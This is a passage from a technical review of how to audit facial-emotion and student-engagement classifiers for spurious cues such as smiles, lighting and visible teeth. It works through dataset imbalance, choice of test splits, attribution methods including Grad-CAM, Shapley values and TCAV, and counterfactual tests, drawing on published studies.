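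Cropping each clip to the face removes most of the background, but a model can still identify the room from the lighting and the camera. Gupta and colleagues report that poor lighting was one of the most common problems in DAiSEE. If students in dark rooms happened to have lower engagement labels, a model could learn to associate darkness with disengagement.

To look for such hidden cues, Hosseini and colleagues train a model to guess which of four datasets a facial image came from. They treat high accuracy as a sign that the datasets differ in lighting, camera resolution, head position or something else unrelated to age, gender and race. A team that has recorded in several rooms can run the same test on its own clips. If a model can identify the room from a cropped face, and the rooms have different proportions of "interested" labels, a classifier could use the room as a shortcut.

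### Acted and natural frustration

In acted recordings, smiles can be linked to emotions in a way that is absent or even reversed in natural behaviour. Hoque and Picard (2011), in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, asked 15 office workers to describe a frustrating experience and a delightful one to a computer character, and encouraged them to show their feelings. To record natural reactions, they then recruited 27 graduate students for a supposed test of a web form. The form rejected their answers, showed a timer and falsely stated that 94.5% of people finished in under two minutes. It ended with nearly unreadable codes to type in, and rejected every attempt. It then asked the students to explain to the camera why they had been so slow. Later, it showed them a video of a laughing baby and asked for a funny story.

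Close to 90% of the people who were really frustrated smiled, compared with about 10% of those who acted frustration. The really frustrated people reported strong frustration afterwards, even though most had smiled. A rule learned from the acted clips, such as "frustrated people don't smile", would identify about nine in ten acted cases but only about one in ten natural ones.

Hoque and Picard also trained five kinds of classifier to distinguish frustration, delight and neutral behaviour from the face and voice. Their average accuracy was 82% on the acted clips and 42% on the natural ones, where always answering "neutral" would have scored 37.5%. The difference suggests that the acted emotions were much easier to tell apart. It does not measure how well a model trained on actors works on other people, because the researchers trained and tested separately on each kind of clip.

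The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups were small, included different people, and were filmed with different cameras. The students were alone in the room, but they knew Hoque and Picard as colleagues and may have smiled out of politeness, as people also do outside laboratories.

A follow-up, *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012), found that the natural smiles still contained useful information. People who watched videos of smiles from the experiment identified the frustrated ones less often than chance would predict. A classifier that used how each smile changed over time separated frustrated from delighted smiles with 92% accuracy. The presence of AU6 and AU12 was not enough to tell them apart, since frustrated participants showed both.

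Recording order also affected how people behaved in the experiment. People often felt awkward when they first spoke to the camera, and some laughed with embarrassment. Hoque and Picard therefore asked two neutral questions and used only the answer to the second. If they had used the first, some "neutral" clips would have contained embarrassed laughter. Tabulating smiles by position in the session would reveal this problem.

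Datasets collected from the web often don't record whether an expression was posed. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) lists clues that it was: a smile with raised lip corners and parted lips but no raised cheeks, a plain background, studio lighting, or a recognisable actor in a film scene. A plain background or studio lighting is weak evidence on its own, and missing cheek movement is not conclusive because real smiles vary. An auditor can still use these clues to estimate whether posed images are more common under some labels than others.

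### Few clips of disengaged students

A model can ignore a rare class and still score well. For example, only 88 of DAiSEE's 1,784 test clips (4.9%) are at the two lowest engagement levels, so a model that never detected low engagement could reach 95% accuracy. Abedi and Khan compared their best model with an earlier one, described in *Improving state-of-the-art in Detecting Student Engagement with Resnet and TCN Hybrid Network* (2021).

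| Engagement level | Test clips | Earlier model correct | Best model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 84 | 0 | 21 |
| High | 882 | 616 | 669 |
| Very high | 814 | 524 | 511 |
| All | 1,784 | 1,140 (63.9%) | 1,202 (67.4%) |

The earlier model classified all 88 disengaged clips as "high" or "very high". A teacher using it to find students who needed help would find none of them. The newer model is only 3.5 points more accurate overall, but it gets 22 of the 88 right. Average recall, which counts all four levels equally, is 34% for the earlier model and 47% for the newer one.

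*Learner Attentiveness and Engagement Analysis in Online Education Using Computer Vision* (Gogawale, Deshpande and colleagues, 2024) explains that most methods try to maximise overall accuracy, so a model gains little by learning about rare classes. DAiSEE has 34 training clips at the lowest engagement level and 2,617 at the second highest. With so few examples, anything the 34 clips share, such as a dark room or a particular student, can become a cue for disengagement.

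Part of the newer model's improvement came from estimates of valence and arousal. Adding them to an otherwise identical model raised the number of correctly classified disengaged clips from 10 to 18. Disengaged students may really look less pleasant or less activated, but the annotators may also have relied on pleasant expressions when judging engagement. The test can't separate these explanations, because it compares the model with the annotators' labels.

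The same problem affects DAiSEE's other labels. *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (Li, 2026) compares eleven models. The one with the highest average accuracy found only 10.9% of the clips labelled as showing any confusion and 14.8% of those labelled as showing any frustration. Li recommends macro-F1, which gives each class's F1 score equal weight, and reports that a new, much smaller model had the best average, 47.7%. However, the four scores listed for that model average only 39.6%, which would put it behind four of the others, though the argument for macro-F1 doesn't depend on that result.

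Even a better measure is imprecise when there are few clips. With four test clips at the lowest level, one more correct answer raises recall by 25 percentage points. Even if all 88 disengaged clips were independent, 22 correct answers would be compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 35%. The clips come from at most 20 people, so the uncertainty is larger than that range suggests.

### Choosing what to hold out

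A random split gives the training and test sets nearly the same mix of people, rooms and labels, so they also have nearly the same spurious links. In the comedy and briefing example, a smile detector would score about 68% on a random test set, as it does on the whole dataset. At a third site where smiling and interest were unrelated and half the people were interested, it would score 50%. A test can reveal a spurious cue only if its clips come from somewhere the link may be different.

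| Test clips come from | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, sessions and sites | Whether the model merely memorised individual clips, if none are near-copies | Cues tied to a person, session or site |
| New people | Reliance on particular faces, voices or habits | Reliance on a room, camera or task that the new people share |
| New sessions | Reliance on clothing, lighting or the topic of the day | Reliance on identity, if the same people return |
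| New sites | Reliance on local rooms, cameras or activities | Cues that have the same link with the label everywhere |

A team can combine these splits. If the same students attend several sessions, it can test on new students in new sessions, but it must then discard clips of new students in old sessions and of old students in new ones. A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself identify the cause. New people may be harder to read, and holding out a site also leaves fewer training examples. Comparing several splits with training sets of the same size helps narrow down the cause.

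Accuracy at a single site can also mislead. At the comedy evening, the smile detector is right about 340 of the 500 people, or 68%. But it marks 80% of the interested people and 80% of the uninterested as interested, so it cannot tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy is high only because most people there are both interested and smiling. Reporting the results separately for interested and uninterested people at each site would show this.

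Splitting has to come before any processing that combines information from several clips. In the speech models, copying recordings before the split put versions of the same recording in both the training and test sets. Normalisation, which rescales features to a common range, can also leak information. One of the papers that Baah-Mensah and Owusu re-examined had already tested its model on new speakers and reached 75.7% accuracy on RAVDESS. Normalising each speaker's recordings separately, including the test recordings, raised accuracy to 84.3%. The higher figure is realistic only if the finished system will also have several recordings of a person before it judges one.

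If the annotators apply the same convention at every site, none of these splits will reveal it, so at least some of the held-out clips need a reference measure that does not come from the annotators, such as self-reports.

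## Using attribution to see which cues the classifier uses

Label tables and well-chosen test splits show which cues a classifier could exploit. Attribution methods estimate which ones a trained classifier does use. The parts of the input that receive a share of the prediction can be pixels, regions of the face, named features such as AU12, or broader concepts such as "smiling". (The facial features that GPT-4o lists when someone asks it to explain an answer are not attributions in this sense, because nobody has calculated them from the model's scores.)

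Researchers on emotion recognition often use these methods but seldom check them. Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2023), in *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning*, reviewed 29 studies. Fifteen explained a model after training, 13 of them using feature attribution. In many cases the researchers printed a few heat maps and discussed what they saw in them. Users evaluated the explanations in only four of the 29 studies.

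### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

A gradient map shows how sensitive the classifier's score is to each pixel. Let Y be the score for "interested" and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i. The attribution of that pixel is

aᵢ = |∂Y / ∂xᵢ|,

the size of the change in the score per unit of change in brightness. Software calculates all these derivatives in one backward pass through the network and displays the large values as bright spots. Bright spots at the lip corners mean that small changes there would alter the score.

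Sensitivity to small changes can mislead. Once a smile is obvious, making it slightly fainter may hardly affect the score, even if removing it would reverse the prediction. The method of integrated gradients therefore starts from a blank image x′, fades in the real image x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂Y / ∂xᵢ) dt, with each gradient taken at x′ + t(x − x′).

These attributions add up to the difference between the real image's score and the blank image's score. Another variant, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps, which removes some of the speckle.

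Grad-CAM works on a deeper layer of the network, where each filter has produced a coarse grid showing where its pattern occurs in the image. The map is

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

Aₖ is the grid of filter k, and αₖ is the average of ∂Y / ∂Aₖ over that grid, which measures how much the filter raises the score. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose one filter responds to visible teeth and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to lowered brows and has a weight of −0.3. A mouth cell with activations of 2 and 0 gets a value of 1. A brow cell with activations of 0 and 2 gets −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero. The map then shows the mouth but omits the brows, even though they counted against "interested". To see the brows' effect, an auditor has to make a second map for the label "not interested".

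Grad-CAM maps are also blurry. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last grid has 7 × 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. In a cropped face, the whole mouth may fill only a few cells.

### Raised or lowered lip corners

Even a sharp attribution map shows only where the evidence is. Li and Mahmoud (2025) point out in *Interpretable Concept-based Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal Human Behavior Modeling* that AU12 (raised lip corners) and AU15 (lowered lip corners) occur in the same part of the face. A bright area at the mouth could mean that the classifier responds to smiles, to sad expressions, or to whether the person is talking. Adding a sign to the map doesn't solve this, because a positive value at the mouth shows that the mouth raised the score for "interested" but not what the mouth was doing.

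To find out whether a classifier treats positive valence as interest, an auditor needs attributions for named features or concepts.

### A Shapley calculation for an uninterested smiler

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the difference between one person's score and the average score. For feature i among n features,

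φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the average score of the people in the dataset who match this person on the features in S. The formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much each changes the expected score, and averaging over every possible order.

Take a classifier that has learned the label probabilities of the invented dataset exactly. It gives interested smilers a score of 0.96, interested non-smilers 0.56, uninterested smilers 0.64 and uninterested non-smilers 0.08. The average is 0.56. For an uninterested smiler, the calculation has four ingredients:

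- Knowing nothing, the expected score is 0.56.
- Knowing only that the person smiles, it is (0.96 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.80.
- Knowing only that the attention cue is missing, it is (0.64 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.36.
- Knowing both, it is 0.64.

The smile adds 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24 if it comes first and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 if it comes second, or 0.26 on average. The missing attention cue subtracts 0.20 if it comes first and 0.16 if it comes second, or 0.18 on average. Together, the two contributions account for the whole difference from the average score: 0.56 + 0.26 − 0.18 = 0.64.

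| Group | Score | Share of smile cue | Share of attention cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested, smiling | 0.96 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Interested, not smiling | 0.56 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Not interested, smiling | 0.64 | +0.26 | −0.18 |
| Not interested, not smiling | 0.08 | −0.26 | −0.22 |

The smile cue's share has an average absolute value of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the attention cue, so the classifier relies slightly more on smiles. The signs matter for individual scores. For an interested person who isn't smiling, the two shares have opposite signs and cancel out, leaving the score at the average.

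A cue's Shapley share differs from the effect of removing the cue. Subtracting the smile's share of 0.26 from the uninterested smiler's score leaves 0.38, but the same kind of person without a smile scores only 0.08. The share is smaller than the effect of removing the smile because its baseline is the average person, who smiles half the time, rather than a person who doesn't smile.

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Two features have four sets, but 17 action units have 131,072, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

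### Concepts for a classifier that works on pixels

This calculation is straightforward only if the classifier's inputs are named features. For a network that takes in pixels, an auditor can use a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV):

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as faces with raised lip corners, and comparison images that don't.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
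3. Fit a straight boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction v that crosses it towards the smiling faces stands for the concept.
4. For each clip labelled "interested", calculate the slope of the score in that direction, ∇Y · v.
5. Report the share of clips in which the slope is positive.

A result of 0.9 means that moving the activations towards "smiling" would raise the score for "interested" in 90% of the clips. Raised and lowered lip corners can be tested as separate concepts. But the result only measures how often the score would rise, not by how much, so 0.9 could come from a strong effect or a tiny one. It also depends on the example images. If the smiling faces are brighter than the others, the "smiling" direction will partly represent brightness. Auditors usually repeat the test with random sets of images in place of the concept images to see what result chance would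 produce.

### Heat maps that match the guidelines

Researchers sometimes judge a classifier by comparing its heat maps with what annotators were told to look for. *Joint Engagement Classification using Video Augmentation Techniques for Multi-person Human-robot Interaction* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with recordings of 12 families in which a parent and a young child read stories with a robot. Two annotators rated each pair's engagement in every five-second clip, paying attention to touch, closeness, head angle and smiling. The researchers trained several video networks on these ratings and designed a score that compares each Grad-CAM map with two reference images, one of movement and one of the people's bodies, with extra weight on the head and upper body.

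Kim and colleagues show the maps for one test clip rather than average scores. The ordinary network's map was brightest in a corner of the scene, while the maps of networks trained with swapped faces or varied backgrounds had bright areas on the parent's or child's face. The researchers conclude that these networks had become sensitive to subtle social cues, but acknowledge that the maps do not pinpoint which ones. A bright area on a face could mean that the network was using a smile, a gaze or the identity of a familiar child.

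The researchers also blacked out the faces to test the networks without them. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 60.9% for one network, from 60.1% to 55.8% for another and from 61.2% to 50.0% for a third, though they write that performance did not degrade. All these figures may be too high, because the researchers copied 8,143 clips to balance the classes before they split the dataset.

A closer match between the heat maps and the guidelines would still not have validated the labels. If the guidelines count smiling as a sign of engagement, annotators will follow them, the network will learn from the annotators, and the heat maps will match the guidelines. The match confirms only that the network has learned the annotation convention. In the invented dataset, a perfect interest detector gives smiles no weight, so it would match instructions that mention attention and enjoyment less well than the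 classifier that uses both cues.

Experts who judge a heat map by intuition can also miss a spurious cue. A highlighted copyright tag in a photograph of a horse is obviously wrong, but a highlighted smile looks like a sensible reason to call someone interested. Reviewers who assume that smiling shows interest will therefore take the heat map as a sign that the classifier works, even though the same assumption produced the fault.

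### A concept model that counts smiles as engagement

Li and Mahmoud built their network so that its explanations would resemble an expert's. They imagine an expert explaining why someone seems engaged in a conversation, and call engaged smiles "a strong positive indicator of engagement". Their network estimates concepts, including action units, gaze and head position, then predicts the label from them. It also produces a small map for each action unit, so it can report AU12 and AU15 separately.

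The engagement experiments used video conversations between experts and novices and measured performance with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions match the labels exactly. The concept model reached 0.59 from video alone and 0.80 with sound, compared with 0.83 for the best conventional network. Requiring the model to use named concepts therefore reduced performance only slightly, and the voice contributed a great deal.

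The percentage that the model attaches to each concept indicates whether the network detected that concept, although Li and Mahmoud describe it as a contribution to the prediction. The training penalty has three parts: one for wrong labels, one for wrong concept probabilities, and one for maps that miss the expected part of the face. The second part trains each percentage to match whether the action unit is present, so 99% for AU12 means that the network has detected a smile. A network that detected every smile but gave smiles no weight in the final step would display the same 99%. The maps are neat because the third part trains the AU12 map to cover the region where AU12 occurs.

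In one of their examples, the engagement score was between 0.4 and 0.5 while a participant listened without much of a smile. It dropped to 0.05 when the person was distracted, then rose above 0.5 when they rejoined the conversation. AU12, the action unit for smiling, then reached 99.6%, but the person was also looking straight ahead and talking. The smile might have raised the score, or it might merely have accompanied the gaze and the voice. Shapley values for the concepts would be a better way to estimate how much each one contributed.

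In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap between detecting a cue and using it. They trained one network to recognise blond hair from photographs in which hair colour and gender were almost perfectly linked, and another from a nearly balanced set. A simple model could predict a person's gender from the internal features of both networks almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.982 for the first and 0.972 for the second, but the first network did far worse at recognising blond hair on people who didn't fit the link between hair colour and gender.

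Attributions are a more useful test when combined with an independent measure of interest. Among uninterested people in the invented dataset, the smile cue's share is +0.26 for everyone the classifier gets wrong and −0.26 for everyone it gets right. A team with self-reports of interest could look for the same pattern in its own classifier's errors.

### From single clips to the whole dataset

A single heat map may not be typical, and thousands are too many to study by eye, so the simplest solution is to average them. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, trained three kinds of network on AffectNet and tested them on photographs of children, adults and people over 60. They made a gradient-based map for each photograph and aligned it to a standard face shape, so that features such as the mouth were in the same place on every map. They then averaged the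 maps for each expression and age group.

All three networks did much worse on neutral expressions when the person was elderly, often classifying them as angry or sad. But the average maps differed little between age groups. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that the networks used the same facial regions for everyone and confused wrinkles with frowns. If so, the maps correctly showed which regions the networks used but did not reveal this confusion.

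When the researchers gave older faces more weight in training, the best network's average F1 for elderly people rose from 0.75 to 0.81. They argue that changes in the maps help explain this. However, recognition of neutral expressions improved most, even though their maps stayed largely the same. The map for happiness changed, but the network had already recognised happiness well. Only one test collection included elderly people, with 114 photographs per expression.

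Averaging by position works poorly if people move around in the frame. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average by named part instead. Software outlines each part of the image, such as the eyes or a watermark, and the attribution of part i is

āᵢ = (1 / Zᵢ) Σ aₚ,

where the sum runs over the pixels p in that part and Zᵢ is their number. The researchers then average these values, or the rank of each part, over many images. In a test with planted watermarks in random corners, the watermark averaged 0.0135 and the animal's mane 0.0051. For faces, the parts could be the lip corners, cheeks, eyes, hair and background.

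Dividing each part's attribution by its number of pixels keeps large parts from ranking highest just because of their size, though a small part can then rank highest because of a few bright pixels. An older method, SpRAy, groups similar heat maps into clusters, which may reveal several strategies within one model. Hinns and Martens note that it would probably split a moving watermark into several clusters. Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly with complex features and with datasets in which few examples broke the spurious link.

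### Comparing the classifier with a smile detector

An average map also needs something to compare it with, since a bright mouth could be normal for any classifier of faces. The method of Achara and colleagues, called OSCAR, compares three models. Applied to smiles, it would work as follows:

1. Take the interest classifier under audit. Train a second interest classifier on clips in which smilers and non-smilers have the label "interested" about equally often, and a third model that simply detects smiles.
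2. Make a heat map from each model for every test image, divide it into regions, and rank the regions by their average attribution.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Use the ranking of the balanced classifier to predict the other two by linear regression, and keep the parts that it fails to predict, e(audited) and e(smile).
5. Calculate the correlation between e(audited) and e(smile).

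A high correlation means that the audited classifier differs from the balanced one in the same regions that the smile detector uses.

Achara and colleagues tested this on hair colour and gender in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. Their 10,000 training images included only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. The correlation was 0.96 for one type of network and 0.85 for another. It fell as they added more images from these two groups, and eventually became negative. When hair colour and gender were strongly linked, the most suspicious regions were in the lower face. As the link weakened, these regions shifted towards the hair. Retraining the models from different random starting points gave similar correlations, even though individual heat maps often change between such runs.

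The researchers also calculated p-values by shuffling the regions, but neighbouring regions of a blurry map are far from independent, so these p-values are probably too small. They got stronger evidence by reducing the influence of the suspicious regions and increasing that of the others. This raised accuracy for the worst-off combination of gender and hair colour from 20.8% to 74.8% in one network and from 17.2% to 38.0% in the other. When they moved the weights to random places in the first network, accuracy for that group averaged about 21%. The same reweighting made little difference on chest X-rays, where signs of sex are spread over the whole image.

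OSCAR needs aligned images and a label for the suspected attribute, so it can only test cues that someone already suspects. Because it takes a median over all images, it can miss a cue that matters for only some of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses cues that vary from image to image, but its method also starts from known attributes. Smiles are harder to test for because parted lips accompanied interest in Reeve's experiment. The attribution map would be bright at the mouth for a classifier that relied on smiles, but also for one that had correctly learned to use parted lips.

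### Turning attributions into words

Verbal descriptions can distinguish cues that occur in the same part of an input. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) developed a method for producing such descriptions for audio. They divided each recording into 0.1-second pieces, silenced different pieces, and measured how the classifier's output changed. They then kept the most important tenth of the recording and had six audio-language models describe it. A language model condensed the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts, and the researchers kept the concepts that at least three of the six models supported.

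The method was tested on five classifiers, each trained on recordings in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five did significantly worse when the second sound was absent, showing that they had learned to use it as a shortcut.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concept found for the accompanying sound |
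|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" only |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The method clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts. It also correctly produced no clock concept for the dog classifier, which had not learned to rely on clocks. Concepts for the accompanying sounds did not appear for classifiers trained without those sounds. The language models had no list of sounds to look for, so this method is more promising for finding unexpected cues than methods that need a list of suspected cues. It mislabeled some sounds, such as applause as "explosion" and a dog as "sneezing".

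A team could try the same approach on video by having vision-language models describe the moments or regions most important to the classifier. A useful description would name the visible cue, such as "smiling with raised cheeks." A model that has learned the annotators' habit might well write "looks engaged" instead, which would hide the cue.

### When cues occur together

Correlated features can receive credit for one another. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for attentive people and 0 for everyone else. Half the people are attentive, including 80% of smilers and 20% of non-smilers. For an attentive smiler, learning about the smile first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8, while learning about it after attentiveness changes nothing. The smile's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.15, although the classifier never uses smiles.

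This happens because v(S) averages over people who match on the known features, and most smilers in this group are attentive. Filling in the unknown features from randomly chosen people instead makes the smile's share exactly zero. But this method can create combinations of features that never occur in real faces, and the classifier's score for them may be meaningless. In the invented dataset of 1,000 clips, smiles and attention are unrelated, so both methods give the same shares.

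Splitting a cue into several features can also make it look less important. Suppose software records every smile in the invented dataset as AU6 and AU12, which always occur together. For an uninterested smiler, each action unit then gets about 0.13 and the missing attention cue gets −0.17. Attention looks like the most important feature, even though the two action units together contribute 0.25. Before ranking features, an auditor should add up the shares of those that belong to the same expression.

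### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

Attribution is most reliable when the auditor already suspects a particular cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in X-rays and dog photographs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that the networks trained on these images used a cue, they added it to other images, and the prediction changed to the class linked to that cue more than 85% of the time.

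The tag stood out in heat maps of images that contained it. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even though the researchers knew what to look for. On images without the planted cue, the maps did not clearly show that a network was faulty. They also highlighted the tag in networks that didn't use it. These false alarms are a serious problem for audits of smiles, because a mouth with visible teeth has strong edges, and Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that many heat-map methods behave much like edge detectors, whatever the model has learned. An auditor can check for this by making the same maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. If the mouth is just as bright in those maps, its brightness is little evidence of what the interest classifier uses.

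Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some participants knew about the possible spurious cues. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
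|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Among the others, SmoothGrad and TCAV still lowered the faulty model's median score from 4 to 3. But a score of 3 indicates doubt rather than rejection, and a developer with a deadline might release the model anyway.

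Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heat maps contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. Given heat maps from networks it had not seen, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given lists of influential training images, it was right 80% to 89% of the time. But training this classifier required many networks with the same known fault. An auditor who doesn't know the cue cannot make such a collection, so the method would not help them find it, though the result is a reason to develop better tools. The images also showed only simple shapes.

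A classifier can also make errors because a cue is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not show why, because the patch was not in the test image. Finding the cause required tracing the error back to the training images. Similarly, a classifier may give interested people low scores because they aren't smiling, and a map of their faces has no smile to highlight. Shapley values can show the effect of a missing smile if smiling is one of the named features. In the invented dataset, the absence of a smile has a share of −0.22 for interested people.

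A team can test its attribution method before relying on it. In an experiment with photographs of faces, *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to a growing share of the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trains a separate classifier at each step. As the classifiers come to depend on the block, a sound method should attribute less of their predictions to real features of the images. A team can run the same test on recordings of interested and uninterested people. If the method misses the block, it is unlikely to detect a subtler cue such as a polite smile.

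## Testing whether changing the cue changes the prediction

Attribution only estimates how much a cue contributes to a prediction. To check the estimate, an auditor can vary the cue and see whether the prediction changes with it. There are three ways to do this, in rising order of strength and cost:

1. Compare the classifier's results on clips with and without the cue.
2. Score the conflict clips separately from the rest.
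3. Edit the cue in each clip while holding the rest of the face fixed.

The simple comparison requires only a record of who is smiling. Scoring conflict clips also requires a measure of interest that does not come from the annotators. Editing clips requires software that can add or remove a smile without changing anything else, which is difficult.

The table shows the result each test would give on the invented dataset of 1,000 clips. The last column assumes a perfect edit, which removes the smile from every smiler and adds one to every non-smiler.

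| Classifier | Output "interested" (smilers, non-smilers) | Correct (smilers, non-smilers) | Correct on conflict clips | Outputs changed by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile only | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Both cues | 100%, 50% | 50%, 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Attention only | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |

Comparing accuracy between smilers and non-smilers would miss the worst classifier, the smile detector, because it classifies half of each group correctly. Comparing its outputs for the two groups would reveal the problem. A difference in outputs is suspicious here only because smilers and non-smilers are equally interested. In real recordings, the groups may differ in interest, so an auditor should compare smilers with non-smilers who reported the same level of interest.

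The classifier that uses both cues predicts the labels best. It gets half of the conflict clips right, as random guessing would, but all its errors are on uninterested people who are smiling. An auditor should therefore report results for these people separately from results for interested people who aren't smiling.

Auditors can run this test without measuring interest, because they compare each clip with its own edited version. The test shows whether a classifier uses smiles, but not how often that leads to errors. Scores are worth recording as well as decisions. If a classifier has learned the label probabilities exactly, removing an interested person's smile lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.56 without changing the decision. Across all people who smile, the average drop is 0.48.

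For a vision-language model, the equivalent is the probability of each possible answer, if the software provides it. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that judging these models by their written answers alone understates how well they agree with experts on fine-grained facial emotion.

### Visible teeth and recognised emotions

Tsangko and colleagues used the simple comparison to study visible teeth. One annotator marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 AffectNet images, 500 for each of seven emotions.

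| Emotion | Teeth visible | Teeth not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 378 | 122 |
| Fear | 329 | 171 |
| Disgust | 309 | 191 |
| Surprise | 274 | 226 |
| Anger | 196 | 304 |
| Sadness | 146 | 354 |
| Neutral | 112 | 388 |

They then asked ten vision-language models to name the emotion in each image. GPT-4o did best, with an average recall of 0.56 when teeth were visible and 0.45 when they were not. (The list of models includes GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version, so these results are probably from that model.) A conventional classifier trained on facial expressions scored 0.46 and 0.39.

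The gap doesn't prove that GPT-4o used teeth, because the two groups of images differ in other ways. The mix of emotions alone can't explain the gap, though, because average recall gives every emotion equal weight. The mix would distort plain accuracy, since the images with teeth include more than three times as many happy faces as neutral ones, and happy faces are usually easy to recognise. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap.

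Expression strength could explain why GPT-4o's recall is higher for faces with visible teeth, since people tend to show their teeth when they laugh or scream. Suppose a classifier ignores teeth and recognises 65% of strong expressions and 35% of weak ones. If 70% of the faces with visible teeth and a third of the others have strong expressions, its recall will be 0.56 with teeth and 0.45 without, the same as GPT-4o's.

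The direction of the gap also fits the simplest shortcut poorly. A classifier that predicted "happiness" whenever it detected teeth would get every other emotion wrong in those images, so its average recall there would be only 1/7, or 0.14. A better test would count how often a classifier labels angry or frightened faces as happy, with and without visible teeth, among expressions of similar strength.

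Tsangko and colleagues came closer to this by looking at GPT-4o's mistakes about teeth. They asked GPT-4o to name the emotion and report several facial features, and it was right about teeth in 69% of the images. When it reported teeth that weren't visible, its average recall fell to 0.33, and it classified most of those faces as happy, including all the surprised ones. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o infers a smile from teeth and happiness from the smile.

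GPT-4o may instead have classified a face as happy first and then reported teeth because happy people often show them. This is more plausible because the required answer format put the emotion before the features. Its emotion labels were correct for 61% of the images where it reported teeth that weren't visible, compared with 50% of those where it correctly reported that no teeth were visible. Many of the faces in the first group were therefore probably closed-mouth smiles.

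The same problem affects a regression in which the researchers predicted GPT-4o's valence and arousal ratings from the features it had reported. The features accounted for 72% of the variation in valence and 77% in arousal. Raised eyebrows had the largest positive coefficient for valence, 0.64, compared with 0.08 for visible teeth. But GPT-4o gave the ratings and the features in the same answer, so the regression shows that its answers were consistent, not that the features caused the ratings.

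The prompt may have created some of this consistency. It included an example answer in which a happy face had visible teeth, raised eyebrows, open lips and a valence of 0.85. The other vision-language models did not receive the example. An auditor could repeat the test without the example, or with one of an angry face showing its teeth, and see whether the links change. The audit should also use current models, because GPT-4o is several generations old.

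### When the face and the voice disagree

People often sound different from how they look, so recordings with sound are a natural source of conflict clips. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, collected 1,500 clips from films and television. In 500 of them, only the video matched the true emotion, in another 500 only the audio did, and in the rest both did. Emotion-LLaMA, which takes in video, sound and text, performed 12% worse on the clips where only the video matched than on those where only the audio did.

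The researchers then changed how much weight the model gave to sound. Emotion-LLaMA normally represents a clip with 256 units of video and one unit of audio. They trained versions that received more and more copies of the audio unit, which added no information. Performance rose on clips where the video was right and fell on clips where the audio was right, until the bias reversed. Performance hardly changed on clips where both were right, so a test set without conflict clips would not have shown the shift.

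Emotion-LLaMA, the model under test, helped determine the emotion labels that the test treats as correct. Each clip's label came from a majority vote among three labels, one from Emotion-LLaMA and two from GPT-4o. Three annotators checked the labels, but self-reports from the people in the clips would be more independent of the model.

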